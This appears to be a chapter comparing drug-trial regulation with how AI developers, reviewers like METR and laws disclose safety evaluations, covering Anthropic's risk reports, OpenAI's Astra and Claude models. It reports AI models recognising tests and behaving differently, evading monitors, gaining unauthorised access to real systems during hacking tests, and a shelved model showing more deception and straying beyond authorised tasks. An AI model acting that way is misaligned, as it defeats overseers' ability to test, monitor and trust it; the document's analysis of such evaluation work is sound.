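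| Certainty of the evidence | Do the tests resemble real networks and real attackers? |
| Values and preferences | How do the people affected weigh these effects, and how much do they differ? |
| Resources | What would it cost to monitor K's users? |
| Equity | Would small organisations suffer the attacks while large ones get the benefits? |
| Acceptability | Would the people exposed to the risk accept it? |
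| Feasibility | Can the developer enforce the planned restrictions? |

Only the third row concerns the quality of the evidence. Without such a table, a panel might discuss the other seven rows' questions without recording its answers. *The GRADE evidence-to-decision framework*, which describes how 15 guideline panels used the method, notes that panels rarely record these judgements systematically. The table doesn't make the judgements correct, and rating certainty takes judgement too, as the philosophical debate about values in science would suggest. But it lets a reader who disagrees with a recommendation find which row they disagree with.

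### When regulators have the same trials

Comparing FDA and EMA decisions is a natural way to test whether shared evidence leads to shared verdicts. For drugs that both agencies approved between 2013 and 2023, *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* finds that the EMA's decision came about a month later on average, but ranged from 11 years earlier to 9 years later. *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs* finds a larger gap, with the FDA first for 15 of 17 drugs and a median difference of 363 days. These figures measure differences in timing. They leave out drugs that one agency approved and the other refused, so they can't show how often that happens.

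Agencies can also reach the same verdict for different reasons, which a simple count of approvals would not show. *FDA first to global follow-on* examined cancer drugs that the FDA had approved through faster procedures and other regulators approved later. In 19 of 28 cases, the EMA relied on the same main trials as the FDA but differed in at least one part of its analysis. Australia's regulator fully matched the FDA in 5 of 18 cases.

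When two regulators reach different decisions about a drug, the first thing to check is whether they had the same evidence. For drugs that Canada rejected or whose makers withdrew them, *New drug submissions in Canada* compares what the company gave the Canadian and American regulators, including the number of main trials, their methods and the patients enrolled. If the American file contained an extra trial, the regulators may have reached different decisions without disagreeing about anything.

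Another reason is that regulators tolerate different amounts of uncertainty. In a single-arm trial every patient gets the new drug, so nobody can directly compare them with untreated patients. *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation* cites research that found the FDA more willing than the EMA to accept the uncertainty of such trials. It argues that the choice depends purely on subjective preference, but the choice is partly scientific, because regulators can also disagree about how much a missing comparison group could distort the result. Even when they agree on the likely distortion, more analysis won't settle how much of it to accept.

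### Aducanumab

Regulators openly disagreed about aducanumab, an Alzheimer's treatment from Biogen. It removes amyloid, a protein that builds up as plaque in patients' brains. Biogen ran two large trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, and stopped both in March 2019 because they seemed unlikely to succeed. It then analysed three more months of data. Patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined more slowly than those on placebo, but ENGAGE had still failed.

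FDA staff disagreed about what this meant. The clinical review was favourable, while the statistical review found the evidence inadequate. Dickson, Hennessey and colleagues (2023), in *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer’s disease space*, trace much of the later controversy to the conflict between these reviews and to how the FDA's outside advisers interpreted them. They argue that opinions hardened at the advisers' meeting and hindered a fair assessment. In their view, the later success of lecanemab, another drug that targets amyloid, makes it easier to reconsider the evidence. That success makes it more plausible that removing amyloid can help, but it can't explain why one of aducanumab's trials failed.

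In November 2020, ten of the 11 advisers voted against the drug and none voted for it, according to *Conventional Versus New Treatment*. They were concerned about the trials' conflicting results and brain swelling, a side effect. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, and three advisers resigned.

The FDA based its decision on a different question, using a procedure called accelerated approval. This procedure allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market because of its effect on a surrogate, a measurement that should predict a benefit to patients. For aducanumab, the surrogate was the amount of plaque on brain scans. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* points out that nobody had asked the advisers whether plaque was a suitable surrogate.

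| Who | Main question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| FDA clinical reviewers | Do the trials show that the drug slows decline? | Yes |
| FDA statistical reviewers | Do the trials show that the drug slows decline? | No |
| Outside advisers, November 2020 | Do the trials show that the drug slows decline? | 10 of 11 against |
| FDA, June 2021 | Is removing plaque reasonably likely to help patients? | Yes, but Biogen must run another trial |
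| EMA, December 2021 | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | No |

The advisers' vote therefore doesn't directly contradict the FDA's decision. Someone could consistently believe that the trials had failed to show a benefit and that removing plaque would probably produce one. The EMA agreed with the FDA that brain scans showed the drug removed plaque, but didn't consider the link to patients' symptoms established. The agencies disagreed about what to infer from the scans, and they also applied different legal standards.

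The FDA gave Biogen up to nine years to complete the new trial. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 and ended the trial early, before it could produce results that might have settled the dispute. Outsiders can still see from the public documents where each group disagreed with the others. The documents didn't prevent the resignations or the suspicion that Biogen and the FDA had worked too closely together, which led the FDA's acting head to ask for an independent investigation.

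### What AI evaluators can copy

AI testers could easily copy registration. In K's specimen record, the testers had already registered which results would change their inference. They could also register the main measure, the grading rules and the reasons for excluding a run, and keep any dangerous details sealed until after the test. Someone would then have to compare the plan with the published results. Goldacre and colleagues needed one to seven hours per trial for this comparison, which is little compared with the effort of testing a frontier model.

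Study 329 is a good argument for keeping transcripts. A company may honestly label an event "emotional lability" or "minor boundary violation" and still hide what happened. Because GSK had kept the doctors' original notes, other people could relabel the events some twenty years later. An AI developer that deletes its transcripts and publishes only its categories makes such relabeling impossible.

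The aducanumab case suggests that anyone consulting outside experts should ask them the question that will decide the matter. If K's developer asks reviewers only whether K can break into company networks, and then releases K because its safeguards are good, the reviewers have given no opinion on the safeguards.

### Where the comparison fails

A paroxetine tablet contained the same compound when the trial began in 1994 and when the article came out in 2001. An AI evaluation published seven years after it began would describe a model that few people still used. Developers also retrain models, connect them to new tools and change their safeguards, sometimes without changing the name. The FDA can treat an altered drug as a new product that needs new evidence, but there is no agreed rule for how much an AI model can change before its old test results stop applying. However, AI testers can rerun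 a set of tests on a new version within days and run the old version beside it for comparison, whereas a drug company would have to recruit hundreds of new patients.

Drug trials also define whom their results apply to. Study 329 accepted adolescents who had been depressed for at least eight weeks and excluded those with certain other illnesses or a definite plan for suicide. Doctors can then check whether their patient is similar. Testers have no equivalent description of K's future users and tasks, so they can't draw a random sample of them. Some users will deliberately search for whatever the tests missed. Even regulators can define a population badly. The FDA first approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease of any severity, then narrowed the approval to the early stages a month later.

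Blinding is another medical practice that only partly transfers to AI testing. In Study 329, every patient took identical capsules, so neither the patients nor their doctors should have known who was getting the placebo, which kept their expectations from influencing the results. AI testers can similarly blind their graders by hiding which model wrote a transcript. But a model, unlike a drug, can recognise a test and act differently because of it, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when told about a benchmark. To blind the model as well, testers would need to make the test indistinguishable from real use.

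Drug companies test their own products too, and Study 329 shows what can go wrong. SmithKline Beecham paid for the trial, classified the side effects, and changed the secondary outcomes both before and after it learned which treatment each patient had received. But a drug company can't approve its own drug. It has to give the evidence to a regulator, which can demand more and refuse permission to sell. An AI developer often designs the test, runs it, grades the answers and decides whether to release the model, as OpenAI did with Astra. If it labels a dangerous result too mildly, possibly no one outside the company has both the records to notice and the power to stop the release.

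## What AI companies disclose in system cards and risk reports

Outsiders learn about AI safety tests mainly from two kinds of company document. Companies publish a system card when they release a model, describing the model's tests, its safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. They publish a risk report every few months, which also covers models they use only internally. Some laws now require these documents to include certain information, but developers still decide most of what goes into them.

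### The argument in Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, runs to 186 pages and covers events up to 15 July. It deals with three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2. It is close to a safety case, with an argument made up of eight claims.

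| Claim | Anthropic's wording | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | "unlikely" | The models |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | "low" | Risk |
| 3. Models have unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment | "very unlikely" | The models |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | "low" | Risk |
| 5. Safeguards would limit catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | "likely" | Safeguards |
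| 6. Safeguards would limit catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | "somewhat likely" | Safeguards |
| 7. The threat modelling covers enough | "sufficient" | Completeness |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone engineered deliberately | "low" | Risk |

Covert capabilities include reasoning that doesn't show up in a model's written thoughts. Pervasive misalignment affects a broad range of situations, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in narrow conditions that testers could miss. Either kind of misalignment counts as severe if it could contribute to one of eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself outside the company or poisoning a future model's training data.

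Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critique that goes through the claims one by one, points out that the framework connecting them is true by definition. The risk from each kind of misalignment is

probability that it exists × harm it would cause × share of that harm that nobody prevents.

Disagreements must therefore be about the numbers that go into the formula or the harms it leaves out. Mowshowitz accepts Claim 3 but rejects Claim 6, because a company that has missed misalignment across a broad range of situations has probably not prevented its effects either. Mowshowitz also rejects Claim 7, because Anthropic prepared for the eight pathways it listed, and its success with those shows little about a pathway nobody thought of.

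Claim 3 depends on four weaker claims. The alignment tests and experience with earlier models each make severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately harmful training make it "somewhat unlikely", as does an examination of how Anthropic trained these models. The four claims together support "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent. They probably overlap, since Anthropic would have judged its earlier models by similar tests.

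An invented calculation shows that the same verbal probability can cover estimates that lead to different decisions. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability that a model is pervasively misaligned, and thinks an aligned model is ten times as likely to pass the alignment tests as a misaligned one. A pass lowers the probability to about 1.1%. If safeguards would prevent the harm in 60% of cases, the chance of unprevented harm is at most 0.44%. A second reader thinks misaligned models often recognise tests, so an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass. For that reader, the probability of misalignment after a pass is 5.3%, and the chance of unprevented harm is at most 2.1%. Ruth, the reviewer with a 1% risk threshold, would approve the model on the first reader's numbers and reject it on the second's, even though both readers might describe the misalignment as "very unlikely".

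Anthropic and Mowshowitz disagree about this ratio. Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment tests. Mowshowitz thinks evaluation awareness would undermine them much more if the model were dangerously misaligned, which is the case that matters for the ratio.

Anthropic lists four limitations of its argument: covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, evaluation awareness may be more common, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful. It also acknowledges that several other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Sceptical readers can start with these points. But Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic several times concedes an objection without changing its conclusion.

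### Why the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

In Mowshowitz's reading, the claims would still support a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. Because the claims and the rating are separate, a reader who finds this too cautious can accept the claims and still rate the risk "very low". Mowshowitz would keep the "low" rating, and adds that Claim 8 already puts one part of the risk at "low", so the total could hardly be "very low".

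The incidents were the three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Mowshowitz adds a figure more relevant to the safeguards: models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in the evaluation. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old transcripts after similar events at OpenAI. Part of the case for Claim 5 is that a model would have to plan a catastrophe many times to succeed once, and that someone would catch it at least once. The incidents are evidence that Anthropic's monitoring could miss a great deal, though they don't refute this argument, since the models may not have been hiding anything.

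The two ratings are hard to compare because Anthropic had also restructured its argument. Anthropic's earlier *Risk Report* (2026), from February, called the threat "sabotage" and organised its case around prior expectations and an alignment assessment, among other claims. Readers therefore can't match the claims in the two reports to see which one became weaker.

Outsiders can check the inferences most easily of the four layers between a test and a decision. Mowshowitz disputed many of them without any private data. The observations are harder to check, because researchers can run their own tests on released models but not on Model 2, and they can't search Anthropic's internal logs. Anthropic gives the risk estimate only as a word. Outsiders can see part of the verdict, since Anthropic uses Model 2 internally and does not plan to release it. However, the decision not to release it is poor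 evidence that the model is dangerous. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have specialised it for internal work, may consider it too dangerous to release, or may not want to help competitors.

### Applying an old threshold to new results

The August report also explains that Anthropic has changed two capability thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz, the new definitions are more specific than the earlier, simpler ones.

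*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the new research threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, because more staff or computing power could also speed up research. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

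The result depends on which earlier pace is used for comparison. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Suppose a measure of ability would normally rise by 9 points a year, once rose by 12 points a year for an extended period, and now rises by 19. The current pace is 2.1 times the normal one but only 1.6 times the fastest one. If an older threshold had required only twice the normal pace, a reader with all three figures could see that the company had crossed the old threshold but not the new one, which they could not learn from a statement that the company was "below the threshold."

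The gap between two models can also depend on the measure. In a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. On a general index of ability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead. Mowshowitz equates that lead to about a month of progress, but suspects that the index understates Model 2's ability because Anthropic didn't train it for a broad range of tasks. Because both results are public, someone who cares mostly about automated research can ignore the index.

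The new weapons threshold is narrower than the old one. Mowshowitz notes that it considers only whether a model can "substitute for the scarce human expertise" that developing a novel weapon would require, and finds this a reasonable main scenario but worries about relying on it alone. Suppose K, the invented model, can't replace a specialist but helps a competent laboratory screen a hundred times as many designs. K would be below the new threshold, but a reader who prefers the old, broader wording might well judge that K had crossed the old one. That reader would need the screening result, which the company might leave out once its own threshold no longer depends on it.

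Anthropic makes the old wording easy to find by listing every version of its policy with a marked-up copy showing the changes. Three of these versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold, or find some other way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. There is a case for allowing this, because a company that could never relax a rule would avoid strict ones. But Mowshowitz wants much stronger reasons for a change made just as a model approaches the threshold. Publishing results that readers can compare with both the old and new wording would make a convenient change easier to notice.

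In August, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quoted the research threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic judged that it hadn't met this threshold but was less confident than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic had already met the threshold by July.

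On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it didn't think the model had met the threshold, although it was uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its planned share sale, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. Zinner explains that both statements can be true because the system card covered one model, while the filing relied on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The policy counts expected acceleration because benchmark results come only after the research that produced them, which is too late.

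To assess a verdict that depends on a forecast, readers would have to know which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected and by when. Zinner found none of this in the filing, and no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. The consequences of meeting the threshold are also partly undecided. The policy calls for extensive recording of critical AI development work and for using AI to look for insider threats, including from AI systems, but Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications."

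### A rating that depended on missing filters

Anthropic also raised its February rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In May 2025, the company began deploying models with classifiers, filters that block help with making biological weapons. These filters did not run on contractors' conversations with the models until April 2026.

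The rating changed because Anthropic had been wrong about where its filters were running. Nobody had to change a threshold or a view about acceptable risk. A reader who saw only the rating "very low" could not have known that it depended on those filters. If the February argument had included a claim that the filters covered all traffic, with a log as evidence, an auditor could have tested that claim, and everyone would know which step to revise after it failed.

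### The criticism of company reports in 2025

Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes many of these problems. It compared three companies' biology and hacking tests in 2025, and OpenAI's biology results for o3 were one of its several examples.

OpenAI argued that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking challenges. But its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them without internet access, and OpenAI didn't state what score would have been sufficient. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It published results from six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison, so readers couldn't tell whether DeepMind thought the model was weaker than an expert or that even an expert-level model would be safe. Gemini's hacking scores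 did look low enough to support DeepMind's conclusion, although DeepMind named no threshold for those either.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons. It gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. It also repeatedly described Sonnet 4 as less capable than Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic suspected that Opus 4 might be dangerous, so a weaker model could be dangerous too. Anthropic had warned in an earlier report that one biology test was no longer valid for ruling out danger, but it didn't repeat the warning for Claude 4.

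Anthropic's scores may have been too low. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, it reported 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for the next. METR had obtained 0.51 with the older version. Anthropic pointed out that its scores and METR's weren't directly comparable, but Stein-Perlman thought it should have explained why. If METR's score was higher because of better elicitation, the effect of that elicitation was ten times as large as the apparent improvement between versions.

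One commenter on the post defended high thresholds, arguing that current tests didn't require long-term memory or learning on the job, so a high score overstated a model's usefulness in real work. The argument is reasonable, and other people could test it by giving models longer projects. The companies could have published this kind of reasoning next to their scores.

Stein-Perlman had asked for the results, the companies' interpretation of them, and what would change the companies' minds. In a comment, however, Stein-Perlman doubted that evaluation results would often influence companies' safeguards or their decisions about training and release. By August 2026, OpenAI had provided a clear counterexample. It slowed development of Astra after internal tests, as its own framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

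### Whether the 2026 documents answer it

The August risk report answers part of the criticism, because it sets out an argument in numbered steps and gives conditions under which that argument would fail. Most of this effort went into misalignment, however, while Stein-Perlman had criticised the reports on dangerous abilities. In 2025 Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic did not treat its alignment tests as essential to its safety argument. Those tests now support one of its central claims, so weaknesses such as evaluation awareness matter more.

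For biology and hacking, companies have largely stopped arguing that their best models are too weak to be dangerous. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) describes one model released under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has fewer of these safeguards. The assessment is connected to the release decision much more clearly than it was for Sonnet 4, because the company restricts the dangerous abilities instead of denying them. Readers now have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and the missing filters show that a claim that they are also needs evidence.

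In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 based its conclusion about alignment risk on a comparison with Claude Fable 5. Opus 5 was not more capable overall, it showed no new alignment problems, and Anthropic had rated the alignment risk from Fable 5 as very low. These reasons are easy to follow and to check against each other, but the conclusion depends on the rating for Fable 5. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" in a report that covered Mythos 5, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5. Anyone relying on the Opus 5 card then had to revise its conclusion too, although nobody had retested Opus 5.

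OpenAI also relies on comparisons. For GPT-6 Astra, it simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. A monitor raised about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on such work, if the monitor detects misbehaviour equally well in both. It doesn't show that Astra is safe enough, because the rate could have halved from 10% of tasks to 5%, which would still worry most reviewers, or from 0.01% to 0.005%, which might worry few.

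The condition about the monitor matters because Astra could evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to. OpenAI explains how it weighed this finding against Astra's better results in other tests. Readers can dispute that reasoning, for example by arguing that a model able to evade monitors would also look better in those tests. In 2025, outsiders often had no access to such reasoning.

OpenAI has also been fairly open about one decision to pause training. It paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and held back certain larger training runs for longer while it set stricter safety and security requirements for them. It restarted a large run on 28 August. The pause shows that OpenAI considered its training environment inadequate, which is different from finding a particular model dangerous.

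Google DeepMind's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro also shows which result supported its conclusion. The model solved most of an older set of difficult hacking challenges, enough to reach an alert threshold, but completed none of a newer, harder set from start to finish. DeepMind concluded that the model hadn't reached the critical level. Readers still have to judge whether the harder set is a good substitute for real attacks.

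Other developers' documents from 2025 vary more. xAI's risk management framework made release conditional on a model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about dangerous subjects. The rule is easy to check against a score, but a reader also needs to know why 1 in 20 is safe. In the model card for Llama 4, Meta wrote that its models created no risk of plausibly enabling catastrophic cyberattacks. It described the kinds of test behind this conclusion but didn't give the scores. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published safety benchmark results with its R1 model and rated the model's own safety as moderate, comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. That comparison can help someone choose between the two models, but it doesn't show whether either is safe enough for a particular use.

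### A decision not to release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model was shelved because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

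These accounts contain a verdict and a general description of the evidence. To judge the decision, outsiders would also need the tests, the rates for GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, and the standard that the newer model failed. They could then tell whether the model was much worse than its predecessor or whether OpenAI had become stricter. Other developers would want to know what had changed in training if the model was worse, and they might reconsider their own thresholds if OpenAI had become stricter.

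System cards are poorly suited to describing models that were shelved after failing a test, because companies publish the cards when they release a model. Developers also have little commercial reason to describe how a shelved model failed. But a failed test is particularly informative because it shows where a company's threshold actually lies. A risk report can cover models that the public cannot use, as Anthropic's did for Model 2.

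### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes their general approach to thresholds and to deciding whether safeguards are adequate. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer can therefore comply without publishing a full argument that connects each result to the release decision. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but these aren't automatically made public.

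Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, agree to give more reasoning. They can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories send a report to the European Commission's AI Office before putting a model on the market.

| | SB 53, published report | EU Code, report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test |
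| Reasons | A general method in the company's framework | A detailed justification of why the risk is acceptable, including safety margins |
| What would change the conclusion | Not a separate item | Conditions under which the justification would no longer hold |

The EU report is close to what Stein-Perlman asked for, but it goes to a regulator. Signatories publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. European officials therefore get both the results and the reasoning, but the European public may not get either in full. Readers in California get the results with limited reasoning.

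Companies may also split their disclosures between voluntary documents and ones written to meet legal duties. Anthropic describes the policy behind its risk reports as voluntary and has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. The voluntary policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Cyber risk comes under the compliance framework, so August's "low" rating was not meant to cover people using Claude for cyberattacks. Mowshowitz found it odd that a report on catastrophic risk left that threat out.

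## Outside reviews that grade evidence and conclusions separately

Since 2025, Anthropic has let the non-profit METR review parts of its risk reports and see some of the unpublished evidence behind them. METR judges the argument and the conclusion separately. More than once, it has agreed with Anthropic that a risk was low while criticising the reasons given, and in one case it found the evidence inadequate.

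### How METR grades a claim

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses each main claim in Anthropic's report using three questions.

| What METR grades | Question |
|---|---|
| Adequacy of information | Has the company explained its evidence clearly, or could it easily clear up a doubt by sharing more? |
| Analytical rigour | Does the reasoning support the claim, and is the company as confident as its evidence allows? |
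| Agreement | Is the claim strongly supported, by this report or by other sources? |

Because METR can use other sources to answer the third question, it can agree with a claim even if the company has argued for it badly. Suppose K's developer claims that K is a poor hacker and cites only one easy test. If METR's own harder tests also show that K is a poor hacker, METR can give the claim a low grade for rigour and still agree with it.

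METR also grades the severity of each problem it finds. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim, but METR thinks the key conclusion still holds. A critical issue is likely to affect that conclusion.

### The first review, October 2025

The first report that METR reviewed this way covered sabotage by Claude Opus 4, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say they avoided the name "safety case" because it might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a preset level, when they only wanted to describe the risk. They estimate that it is very low but not negligible, and they leave the verdict open.

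Anthropic rested much of its argument on three general claims, which METR graded along with the conclusion.

| Claim about Opus 4 | Rigour | Information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| It can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical issue | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| It is unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals | Non-critical issue | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
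| Its contribution to catastrophic risk is very low | Non-critical issue | Non-critical issue | Agree |

METR raised three significant issues. Anthropic had argued that a model would need written reasoning to plan how to conceal its motives, so monitors would notice. METR replied that a model might conceal its motives naturally or learn to do so in training, with little sign of it in writing. A model might learn to recognise tests in the same way, which would weaken the alignment assessment behind the third claim. METR also complained that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. Current models could conceivably carry out such sabotage if the company took no precautions. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models gave little cause for alarm.

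The review took about two months, and one exchange changed the evidence. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned thoughts. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nobody could have found this error by reading the published argument. METR also wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had done only one interview when it published.

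An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Opus 4 was the same model throughout, so the counts fell because the argument and explanations improved, not because the model became safer. The counts measure progress only roughly, because some of the final issues were new and Anthropic settled some of the old ones in conversation or private correspondence that readers of the public report can't see.

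### Relying on experience after release

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main doubt was about the alignment assessment. Evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and METR knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so it may have missed more. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents.

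METR also drew on its own tests. The full review, METR (2026), lists a measurement of how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete and preliminary results from several unreleased evaluations.

Weeks of public use are fairly good evidence against frequent, visible misbehaviour, but weaker evidence against rare, hidden sabotage or sabotage that requires access to Anthropic's internal systems. This evidence also comes too late to inform the release decision, and there is none for a model like Model 2 that the company keeps for internal use.

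### A survey of sixteen employees

METR made its sharpest criticism in May 2026, about Anthropic's February risk report. The report argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer rule out dangerous ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

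METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the employee survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

An employee who thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher would have had to choose the same answer as one who thought the chance was 0.1%. Even a unanimous result would therefore have shown only that everyone put the chance below 50%. Anyone using this result to estimate the separate chance of a catastrophe would need a much lower upper limit.

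Five of the 16 employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But when METR asked about the follow-ups, Anthropic said that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic believed this person "was clearly answering something different", and had counted the lack of a direct answer as a no.

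| Stage | Below 50% | Higher answer | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First replies | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After the follow-ups | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| As Anthropic reported it | 16 | 0 | 0 |

One reply out of 16 made little difference to the total. The follow-ups changed four more, and they could hardly have raised the apparent risk, because Anthropic questioned only the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. Some of the other 11 may also have misread the question. METR rated this a minor issue because it found no sign of strong pressure on the five in the summaries it saw. If Anthropic had decided beforehand to question all 16 about their answers, it could have corrected misunderstandings in both directions.

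The survey's wording may also have influenced employees. ASL-4, the stricter level of safeguards at stake, was in the title, and employees read in the first sentence that their answers would be a main input to the decision about that level. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted whether employees could judge such things at all, because its own randomised trials on software developers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work.

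### Agreeing with a conclusion that the report didn't support

Even a better survey would have left two gaps in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, and that this was enough to consider the risk low for the time being. METR thought AI could speed up AI progress enormously without full automation, for example if AI systems did all the programming, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose what to study. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields without arguing that those fields would be automated later. METR thought they probably would be, but wanted an explicit argument.

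The grades in the updated version of the review separate these problems.

| Claim | Rigour | Information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

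The second claim, the step from the model's abilities to the level of risk, is what Toulmin would call the warrant. METR was uncertain about it but still accepted the conclusion because it had other evidence. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating any of them. Anthropic also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how Anthropic staff used the model. This helped, but METR would not have considered the risk very low without the outside evidence. Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with its conclusion.

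A reader who looked only at the severity labels could miss how much METR's conclusion depended on outside evidence. The updated review lists four significant issues, three minor ones and no critical ones, which suggests a report with some weaknesses and a sound conclusion. But an issue counts as critical only if it makes METR doubt the conclusion, and the outside evidence had removed most of that doubt. METR acknowledged that without this evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some of the issues critical if the answers hadn't satisfied it. Grading each issue twice, once on the company's report alone and once on everything the reviewer knows, would show the difference.

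METR published the review in two versions. The original covers Anthropic's report as METR received it, while the updated version assumes that Anthropic will correct the miscounted reply and add that the software improvements in the question were "modest". METR directs readers to the original. Comparing the two shows which criticisms Anthropic could fix by rewriting a sentence and which would need new evidence.

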